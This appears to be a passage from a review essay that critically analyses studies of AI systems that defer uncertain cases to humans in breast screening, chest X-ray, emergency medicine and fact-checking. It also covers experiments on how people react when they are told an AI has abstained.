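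The last column is the most useful to a hospital, which can compare the figure with its own reviewers' accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if reviewers get at least 89% of the deferred audits right, barely below the assumed 90%. If they got 65% right, as the clerk did with the hard cheques, none of the sixteen systems would qualify at its chosen threshold. The lowest requirement is 66.1%, for GPT-5.5.

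The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy is also the same for every system and threshold, although Chatrath and colleagues warn that a more selective policy may send reviewers harder cases. No system was 90% accurate on the audits it kept at any threshold the study tried, so under this assumption automation could save reviewing time but could not make the audits more accurate than they would be with reviewers alone.

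The workload depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis over 31 targets, an average of 53% of audits went to review if reviewers were right 90% of the time, and 76% if they were right 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, every audit went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

The statistics have a smaller problem. According to the method section, the bound should allow for chance variation in the share of cases sent to review, but the computation behind the table treats that share as fixed. The correction would be about 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna, which clears the target by only 0.4 points. The lack of reviewers matters far more, and Chatrath and colleagues list measuring reviewers' success and the time they take as future work.

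## Simulations that pair model abstentions with recorded human decisions

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume how often reviewers would be right, because nobody reviewed their deferred audits. A simulation avoids that assumption by using decisions people have already made on the same cases. The bank, for example, could run its model on last year's cheques, keep the answers that pass the confidence threshold, and for the rest use the numbers the clerk typed at the time. It can then count the errors at every threshold without anyone reading a cheque again.

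### Two kinds of error in breast screening

Most of these simulations use medical images, because hospitals keep both the image and the doctor's reading. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference settles their disagreements. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates giving one of the two readers a model that scores each exam from 0 to 1. The simulation counts exams below a low threshold as normal and exams above a high threshold as suspicious, and it uses the radiologist's recorded decision for the rest.

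The low threshold was set so that 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above it, and the high threshold so that 98% of the normal exams scored below it. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The results were weighted to match the proportions of cancers and normal exams in actual screening. Vara, which develops screening software of this kind, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

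Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mostly at Google and DeepMind, built a more general system called CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns only when to defer. Its training data contain each case's model score, the clinician's recorded opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the model does better, using a weight for how much a missed disease matters relative to a false alarm. It defers when the clinician does better. This is the comparison of s and h from the previous section, with both estimated from the score alone.

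Few sick patients have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Leibig and colleagues instead searched directly for two thresholds. The two methods gave nearly the same results with a large training set, but smoothing did better with a small one.

The British test included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

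| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany, two new sites** | | |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model, with uncertain exams left to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| **UK** | | |
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, plus a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
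| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In Germany the model had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but combining the two gave higher sensitivity and specificity than either had alone. The low threshold cleared 63% of the normal exams without the radiologist. Another pair of thresholds cleared 74% of normal exams and raised specificity to 95.9%, with sensitivity slightly below the radiologist's. A third pair raised sensitivity to 93.3% but cleared only 45% of normal exams and lowered specificity to 91.0%.

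The 2.6-percentage-point gain in sensitivity in the German data comes from cancers that one radiologist missed and the other caught. Every cancer in the data had been found by at least one of the two readers, so by this count the programme's sensitivity was already 100%. The gain therefore doesn't mean that the programme would find more cancers. The simulation doesn't count cancers that both readers missed, whether the model flags or clears them.

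Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would save more work. But then no radiologist's decision would count on exams scoring below the low threshold, which included about 3% of the cancers in the validation data. The second reader would otherwise have caught many of those cancers.

The British data avoid part of this problem, because the 39 months of follow-up include cancers that no reader flagged at the time. This is probably the main reason the British sensitivities are so much lower, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable.

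When CoDoC deferred to two readers and used the setting for fewer false positives, it reduced human readings from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. It flagged about 3 more cancers and about 200 fewer healthy women than the two readers. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in their table imply about 20%.

The CoDoC paper tested for non-inferiority with a margin of five percentage points, which is generous here. The setting meant to catch more cancers found about 14 more than the two readers but falsely flagged about 250 more women, and it still counted as non-inferior on specificity. The paper also claims that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than two readers, using only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was higher, but it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers, so whether it was more accurate depends on how much worse a missed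 cancer is than a false alarm.

A test on 7,074 exams from a New York hospital, with a model from a different developer, gave a larger gain. CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and more than halved the number of readings, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

### How good people are on the cases a model leaves them

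Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, reported the physicians' accuracy on the deferred cases separately, which makes their study easier to check against the system-risk identity. They used 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients in intensive care. Nine physicians had each read between 123 and 414 of the X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model abstained when its estimated probability of the syndrome was between 0.357 and 0.643, which matches the two middle steps of the physicians' eight-step rating scale.

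| | All X-rays | The 20.8% on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy | 80.8% | 69.8% |
| Model's accuracy | 84.7% | 59.6% |
| Model, with physicians on the deferred X-rays | 86.9% | 69.8% |

The physicians were wrong on 19% of all X-rays and on 30% of the deferred ones, where they were still about 10 points more accurate than the model. Because about a fifth of the X-rays were deferred, the pair was about 2 points more accurate than the model alone. A forecast based on the physicians' overall accuracy would have put the gain at about 4 points. The pair had higher sensitivity (79.6%) than the physicians (72.7%) or the model (78.9%), and higher specificity (89.3%, compared with 83.8% for the physicians and 86.4% for the model).

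The opposite arrangement, in which physicians read first and the model decides the cases they are unsure about, reached only 82.4%. The physicians said they were unsure about just 5.6% of the X-rays, so the model decided few cases. A weighted average of the two ratings reached 87.1%, but it requires a physician to read every X-ray.

The margin over the model is small for a test of this size, and the 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap widely. The reference answer is also less reliable than a biopsy. Farzaneh and colleagues scored each physician against the majority view of the others who had read the same X-ray, so on hard X-rays the answer counted as correct may be a mistake that most of them share.

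Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on half of a set of chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka and tested it on the other half. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had judged whether each person needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and the result of that test served as the ground truth. All five systems were better than the radiologists overall. For three of them, deferral raised specificity by a further 1.7 to 5.0 points and required roughly one human reading for every three or four people. It brought no significant gain for the two most accurate systems.

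To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC directly on the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, the improvement was close to zero, so there was hardly any range of scores in which the radiologists were right more often than the model. A rule that used the X-ray itself as well as the score might still identify cases where the radiologists do better.

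A model and a human together can outperform each alone only if they make different mistakes and the model's score shows where. Simulations are good at testing both conditions, and can do so with little effort on thousands of recorded cases before anyone changes how a clinic works.

### Hiding advice instead of handing over the case

In another arrangement, a person decides every case and normally sees the model's prediction, but the system hides predictions that seem likely to mislead. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians check MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, with and without AI help. The help improved their diagnoses overall, but 45.5% of the mistakes they made with it involved automation bias, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues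 identified a range of AI outputs that were especially likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding outputs in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

If that means 41.7% fewer of these mistakes, about 19% of all mistakes would disappear. But clinicians can't use hidden predictions to correct their own mistakes, so some of those would come back. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that Wang and colleagues didn't measure the effect on overall performance.

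Brown and colleagues ran such a simulation with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, and to predict at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, flagged predictions that were probably wrong or uncertain. The system hid those predictions, and the simulation used the clinician's recorded decision instead.

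The records don't show how clinicians would have reacted when shown a prediction, so Brown and colleagues also simulated their reactions. The simulated clinician changes a decision only when the model predicts a worse outcome. The clinician always follows such a warning for patients who are elderly, have a severe complaint, take many medicines or have at least five chronic conditions, and follows it 20% of the time for other patients.

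Each figure below is an AUROC, the chance that a patient with the bad outcome gets a higher risk rating than one without it. The last column gives the range over three kinds of auditor.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
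| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions removed most of the model's benefit at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, and prevented most of its harm at discharge, where the clinicians were better. Vanderbilt was the only place where it left the clinicians better off than having no model, and the gain was less than 0.01. One of the auditors there produced exactly the same figure as the clinicians alone, which would happen if it hid nearly every prediction that could have changed a decision.

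Brown and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in these records. A nurse may correctly rate a patient as urgent, and quick treatment may then keep the patient out of intensive care. The record shows no bad outcome, so the simulation counts the nurse's rating as a false alarm.

### The assumption about the person

Apart from the simulated reactions in Brown and colleagues' study, these designs assume that people's decisions don't change in response to the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, state the assumption explicitly, which is that a person who is told the model has abstained decides as if no model were involved. They list the studies by Farzaneh and by Wang among those that evaluate abstention in this way.

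The simulation uses the person's recorded answer to each deferred case, so it already reflects how hard that case is. Farzaneh and colleagues' physicians got 30% of the deferred X-rays wrong, but they read them mixed in with easier ones. A physician who sees only the difficult fifth might tire sooner and make more mistakes, or, with four fifths of the workload gone, might take longer over each X-ray and make fewer. The records can't show which effect would be larger. If the physicians' accuracy on the deferred X-rays fell from 70% to 60%, the pair would be no better than the model alone.

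The share of positive cases changes too. Leibig and colleagues say that cancer is about as common among the uncertain exams as among all exams, since their thresholds remove cases at both ends. In their design, however, the radiologist also reads the exams above the high threshold, without knowing which ones they are. The exams the radiologist reads therefore include about 97% of the cancers and 37% of the normal exams, which makes cancer about 2.6 times as common among them as in the ordinary workload. If 6 in 1,000 screened women had cancer, the rate among the exams read would be about 16 in 1,000. Radiologists who see cancer more often may become more willing to flag an exam, which would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms.

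People can also draw conclusions from the abstention itself. Leibig and colleagues would have the deployed system fill in a normal report for each exam below the low threshold, so a radiologist who opens an exam with no report filled in knows that the model did not classify it as clearly normal. A careful reader could use that information well, but a reader could also take the missing report as a sign that there is nothing to find. The recorded decisions reflect neither reaction, because the radiologists read those exams without a model.

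A similar problem affects the cases the model answers, if a person still signs them off. The German simulation assumes that radiologists accept every prefilled report and every warning. Leibig and colleagues rightly argue that correcting the model's mistakes could only improve the results, but radiologists may also dismiss correct warnings. Brown and colleagues worry that clinicians might learn that the system shows only its better predictions, and then trust those too much. They propose a trial in which one group of clinicians sees every prediction, another sees only those the auditor lets through, and a third sees none.

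## Experiments on how people decide when told that the AI has abstained

Four experiments with live participants tested whether telling people that the AI has abstained changes what they do, which recorded decisions can't show. In two, each case needed a single answer. In the third, clinicians answered three questions about each patient, and the model sometimes left one blank. The fourth examined how an abstention affects the way people treat the AI's later advice.

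### When each case needs one answer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The task is to decide whether a picture contains an animal. A set of neural networks gave each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the system deferred when the score fell within a range the researchers chose by comparing the model's past answers with those of volunteers. The system deferred on about 1% of pictures. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it answered and on 57.7% of the ones it deferred.

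The researchers picked 80 of the deferred pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. They recruited 198 people online, told them about the AI, including that it sometimes defers, and had each person judge all 80 pictures. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. None of them knew that the AI had deferred on all 80.

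| Message shown with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The paper gives the first two figures. The other two follow from averages it reports.)

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (p < 0.001). Showing the prediction lowered it. On pictures the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, against 50.6% under the other messages. On pictures it had got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points over no message. Bondi and colleagues explain that people tended to be right where the model was right, so a correct prediction had few wrong answers to correct. On the pictures the model got wrong, people were already close to guessing and more easily influenced. The prediction also influenced people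 more when they were unsure of their own answer. Showing a doctor "probably benign, low confidence" on a deferred scan runs the same risk, because the model's predictions are least reliable on deferred cases.

Part of the 3.5-point gain could reflect worse performance on the no-message pictures, which are not quite the baseline that the simulations assume. These pictures were mixed in with flagged ones, and participants knew that the AI deferred on some pictures. A person who notices that a picture has no flag may assume it is easy and look less carefully. A separate group that never heard of an AI would have shown whether this happened.

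The gain is also tiny for the whole system. If the model defers 1% of pictures, a 3.5-point gain on those pictures lowers system risk by 0.035 points, which is 35 fewer errors per 100,000 pictures.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more directly whether it matters that people know the AI has passed a case to them. Their 196 participants each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as airplane or bear. From each picture, the system estimated the chances that the classifier and a person would label it correctly, and it gave the picture to the person if the person's chance was higher. The corrected threshold rests on the same comparison, but here human error was estimated separately for each picture. One group learned that the AI was choosing which pictures to pass on, and also saw five pictures marked as already labelled by it. A second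 group got pictures from the same delegated set with no mention of the AI. A third got pictures drawn at random from the whole test set.

The group that knew was right on 84.5% of its pictures, and the group that didn't was right on 83.7%. Each group had about 65 people, and individual scores varied by 11 to 12 points, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +5 points. The experiment found no effect of knowing, but it was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the Serengeti study.

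The third group's accuracy was only 67.1%. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gap partly to self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, which was higher in both delegation groups when measured afterwards. But the third group saw different pictures. The system had chosen pictures that people find easy for the delegation groups, and easy pictures raise both accuracy and confidence, so I think this comparison is weak evidence for a psychological effect.

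The gap does show how well the system chose which pictures to delegate. The AI was right on 60% of the delegated pictures and on 75.8% of the whole test set, and the AI and the informed group together reached 80.0%. By the system-risk identity, these figures imply that the AI delegated about 17% of the pictures. People in this experiment were more accurate on the deferred cases than on a random sample, the reverse of the result in the chest X-ray simulation. In the Serengeti study, volunteers had labelled 96.1% of a broader set of pictures correctly, while the paid participants were right on about 60% of the deferred ones. The deferral rule in that study used only the model's score, which can't separate pictures that are hard only for the model from those that are hard for everyone.

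### When the AI answers some questions and leaves others

Many real systems give several outputs per case and can withhold one while showing the rest. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have several of these conditions or none.

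The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients, which included the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians rated how likely each of the three causes was and chose treatments. The first three cases came before any mention of an AI. On the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the same screen, but with the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

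The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They picked 28 of the 135 predictions, and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. The table covers only the decisions on those 28, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | These predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
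| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

Wrong predictions cut treatment accuracy by 12 points and led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians who saw the deferral message still failed to give 42% of the treatments their patients needed, compared with 31% without AI.

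The intervals overlap heavily, partly because they include the large differences between patients. The significance tests allow for those differences, so they can detect a change between conditions even when the intervals overlap. The rise in missed treatments is significant at the 5% level, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not.

The finding about missed treatments, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than its p-value suggests because it comes from a secondary outcome. Before collecting data, Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and on that outcome abstention did almost exactly what its designers would want, with 62% against 63%. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but the researchers don't mark that rise as significant. They feature treatments because treatments are what reach the patient, which is reasonable.

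The treatment figures are also slightly inconsistent. An accuracy of 55% means an error rate of 45%, but no weighted average of 42% and 41% equals 45%. Small mismatches are normal because each row comes from its own regression, but this one suggests that the true accuracy under abstention may be a few points higher than 55%.

The cases without AI always came first. If clinicians were tired or hurrying by the seventh or eighth case, some of the extra misses would have happened even without AI. A third group working through all nine cases unaided would have measured this effect.

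On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw and which were 91% correct, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who sometimes saw the deferral message. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough accuracy across all 135 decisions of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Abstention was therefore the most accurate of the three arrangements. Whether it was best for patients depends on how much worse a missed treatment is than an unneeded one. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

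That total also makes abstention look better than it would in practice, because no deployed system knows the diagnoses in advance. A real system would withhold predictions that look uncertain, many of them correct, and clinicians would lose the help those predictions give. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses on purpose, to separate people's reaction to abstention from the quality of the selector, so the experiment does not show how well a whole system would perform.

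### Why people might miss more after a silence

Bondi and colleagues think their participants took the notice as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but this is a guess, because the study didn't record how long people spent on each picture. The clinicians also seem to have taken deferral as a sign of difficulty. They rated the affected cases slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17), but their treatments did not improve. Extra effort may help more with photographs, where looking longer might reveal an antelope on the horizon, than with clinical cases, where a clinician who rereads the case finds the same laboratory values and still has to weigh them.

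Effort can't explain why misses rose. One explanation Jabbour and colleagues offer is that clinicians took the deferral message to mean the model had looked for pneumonia and found none. The treatment figures support this up to a point. When a patient had the condition, a wrong prediction was a score on the "unlikely" side, and clinicians missed 41% of treatments when they saw such scores and 42% when they saw the deferral message. When the patient didn't have the condition, a wrong prediction was a score on the "likely" side, and replacing it with the deferral message removed the harm completely. Both results are what we would expect if clinicians treated the message roughly like a low score.

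The diagnosis figures also fit a general drift towards "no", since clinicians missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones when the AI abstained than when they had no AI. The treatment figures fit less well. The same drift should have reduced unneeded treatments below the no-AI level, but the rate was 41% with abstention and 40% without AI.

The researchers had tried to prevent this misreading. Before continuing, everyone in the abstention group had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options. The correct one was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that the clinician should judge alone. One of the wrong options was that a deferral means "no". However, some participants may have guessed until they got it right, and others may have understood the definition but not applied it several cases later.

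Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things likelier when they come to mind easily. When the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia, the first two are easier to think of. A related explanation is that a high score for heart failure already explains the breathlessness, so the clinician stops looking for a second cause. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations, since all of them predict more misses. It would help to compare cases where both visible scores were low with cases where one was high. If clinicians read a missing score as a "no", they should miss pneumonia in both kinds of case. If another diagnosis draws their attention away from pneumonia, they should miss it mainly when that diagnosis has a high score.

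Experience with decision support tools may make a difference. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% under abstention. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its no-AI level of 61%. Familiarity may have taught the experienced clinicians what a deferral means, but the researchers considered these subgroups too small for significance tests, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often men and more often physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). Age, or something else associated with having used the tools, could still explain it.

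### One question or several

The experiments that measured accuracy with and without a notice compare as follows.

| Study | Questions per case | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | one | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | one | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, diagnosis | three | 63% | 62% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, treatment | three | 62% | 55% |

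Only the first difference is statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues argue that the number of questions matters. When the AI abstains on a photograph, the person has no other AI output to compare the abstention with and must choose an answer. When it abstains on one of three causes, the clinician sees confident scores for the other two and has to decide what the missing score means. The clinician can also leave pneumonia untreated without deciding against it, by not ticking antibiotics.

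I find this plausible, but nobody has tested it. The studies differ in their participants (hospital clinicians or paid volunteers from a website), the difficulty of the cases, what the "without" column means, and how the researchers chose which predictions to withhold. A clean test would give the same clinicians the same patients, ask half of them about pneumonia alone, and report misses and false alarms separately. The main analysis of the Serengeti pictures counts only overall accuracy, so it would not show whether a notice made people miss fewer animals but report more that weren't there, or the reverse. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data or for people of other skill levels. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures, and the notice helped both, though the pattern across the four messages differed.

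Effects of this size would matter in the chest X-ray simulation by Farzaneh and colleagues. If a deferral notice lowered the physicians' accuracy on the deferred X-rays by 7 points, as it may have done for the clinicians here, physicians and model together would lose about 1.5 points of their 2.2-point lead over the model alone. If it raised the physicians' accuracy by 3.5 points, the lead would grow to about 2.9 points. The simulation covered a single condition, so the camera-trap study is closer to it in form, but Jabbour and colleagues' participants are much closer in profession to its physicians.

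### What an abstention does to the next piece of advice

An abstention might also change how people treat the AI's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each problem had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants picked one, read a message from the AI, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

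The researchers told one group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that the advice would help. On two problems picked at random from problems three to six, this group saw only "No advice available." The other group got advice on every problem, but on two of problems three to six, the AI recommended one good option to people who might already have chosen the other. On the last two problems, the AI recommended to participants in both groups a good option they hadn't picked, and the researchers counted how often they switched to it.

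The analysis covered 455 participants, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and understanding. The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest switched 38.2% of the time if the AI had always advised them and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. The other 340 switched 73.4% of the time if the AI had always advised them and 68.1% if it had sometimes abstained.

The difference between the two groups is significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among the less confident isn't significant by itself. So there is fairly good evidence that abstention affects the two groups differently, but only weak evidence that it discourages the less confident from taking advice. The researchers counted people as experts if they rated themselves as good with money. The difference grew as the cutoff became stricter, which is encouraging, although the strictest cutoff left only 30 people. The pattern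 disappeared when the researchers used participants' actual accuracy instead of their self-ratings.

Abstention seems to have done more to keep confident participants taking the AI's advice than to make them take it more often. When their first answer was wrong, the two groups took the advice about equally often before the first abstention (60.6% and 56.7%). Afterwards, the abstention group took it 67.2% of the time, and the group that got advice every time took it 41.4% of the time. These figures come from only 182 answers.

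Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden, since a confident person who gets advice on every problem has to keep deciding whether to overrule themselves. Confident participants reported less burden with abstention (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), and the others reported no change. But burden accounts for an estimated 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of difference, so most of it needs another explanation. Irritation is an obvious candidate. By design, participants in the always-advised group encountered about three disagreements with the AI in the first six problems, while those in the abstention group encountered about one. The researchers checked whether confident participants who encountered more disagreements switched less later and found no sign of it, but they had only 55 such people.

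Jabbour and colleagues' data show a weakly similar pattern. On the predictions that everyone saw, clinicians who had sometimes seen the deferral message were 83% accurate, and those who had never seen it were 81% accurate. The 2-point gap was the same for physicians as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so it showed no sign of depending on training.

Abstaining at random also lowered accuracy in the finance experiment, because all of the AI's advice was sound. On the third to sixth problems, the abstention group's final answers were right 83% of the time, against 91% for the group that always got advice. If the abstention group matched the other group on problems where it got advice, it was right about 75% of the time on the rest, close to the 73% it scored with its first answers. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the abstention notice, and most apparently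 kept it. On the last two problems, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 86% and 87%.

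## Experiments on automating confident cases and delegating the rest

In the previous section's experiments, the AI had already left certain cases to people, and the researchers varied what people learned about it. A designer could instead measure people's accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence and use the results to choose which cases to give them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper they revised in August 2026. They call a case automated when the AI's answer is final and delegated when a person decides, so delegation here is the same as deferral.

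### Measuring what a person adds

The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. It reflects everything that affects the person's answer, including their knowledge, their effort and any bias in how they use x.

If the system automates the statement, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below. It is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To get the most correct answers, the designer should therefore

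automate if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and delegate otherwise.

Chow's rule makes the same comparison with a fixed abstention cost d. Here 1 − V(x), the person's measured error rate at that level of x, replaces d. This is the corrected threshold from earlier, with the cost of the person's time set to zero.

Someone who used the AI's figure perfectly would have an accuracy of at least max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI's answer. So if the person's time is free, automation improves accuracy only when people use the figure badly.

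To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people online in July 2024 and gave each of them 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. For each statement, participants saw the AI's assessment and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a $20 prize, and took 47 seconds per statement on average. The assessments came from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no internet access.

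Participants were right on 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. At x = 0.5, where the AI can only guess, participants were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by copying it. Participants and the AI were equally accurate at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so the best policy is to delegate the statements between those values (45.5% of a random sample) and automate the rest.

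At those two cutoffs, the person's error rates are 0.33 and 0.31. A designer using Chow's rule with a fixed cost of 0.32 would have chosen nearly the same cutoffs, 0.32 and 0.68. In this experiment, V was therefore less useful for placing the thresholds than for replacing a guessed cost with a measured one and forecasting the whole system's accuracy.

The gap between V(x) and the AI's accuracy is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.12. If the time a person spends checking a statement counts as more than 0.12 of an error, the system should never delegate.

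### Five policies and their forecasts

The same V can forecast how well untried policies will perform, provided that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see 0.7 must do equally well whether the AI's assessment is 0.7 or is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. This is a strong assumption, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested the forecasts in a second stage of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They registered five policies and their cutoffs on 20 August 2024, between the first stage and the second, which ran in September. Each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

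| Policy | What people see | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate below 0.33 and above 0.69 | The AI's assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate below 0.40 and above 0.67 | Only that 57% of the delegated statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three signals: 24%, 57% or 81% true | 73.2% | 72.5% |
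| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of its forecast, and the policies ranked as expected, except that the third and fourth were reversed, by 0.2 points. The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat people who saw the AI's assessment on every statement by 2.6 points.

The close match in the first two rows is partly due to how accuracy was calculated. Agarwal and colleagues didn't observe the accuracy on automated statements but calculated it from the AI's assessments in both the forecast and the result, so only the delegated part could miss. A miss of 0.2 points on the total is therefore about 0.4 points on the delegated statements, which is still very close. The third row doesn't test a new policy, since the first stage had used the same one. The fourth and fifth rows are harder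 tests, and the fifth has the largest miss. A joint test of all five forecasts gives p = 0.01, so chance probably doesn't explain every miss.

The fifth forecast was too low because V(0.65) comes from statements on which the AI is fairly unsure, whereas under that policy people judged all the statements. The statements on which the AI was confident were somewhat easier for people too. Without the AI's help, people were right on 64% of the statements in the uncertain middle range and 68.9% overall.

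Simulations use people's unaided decisions, which would have poorly predicted the accuracy of people who see the AI's signal. On statements that the AI rated likely false, people were right 61% of the time alone and 73% with the three-signal display, which matched V's forecast.

### Why the AI's assessment helped so little

Showing people the AI's assessment on delegated statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points (p = 0.44). The system delegates the statements on which the AI has little information, so seeing an assessment of 0.45 instead of 0.60 doesn't help a person much. V is nearly flat in the delegated range, which means that people do about equally well whichever assessment they see.

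Hiding the assessment also saved time, because the policy that hides it delegates fewer statements. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, people spent about 16 seconds per statement with the assessment hidden and 20 seconds with it shown. They spent 45 seconds when they decided every statement with the AI's help. The time saved is a reason to choose the simpler policy, which hides the assessment.

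If the rules require people to make every decision, the AI's assessment is much more useful. It raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, still below the AI's 73.3%. The three-signal display did just as well.

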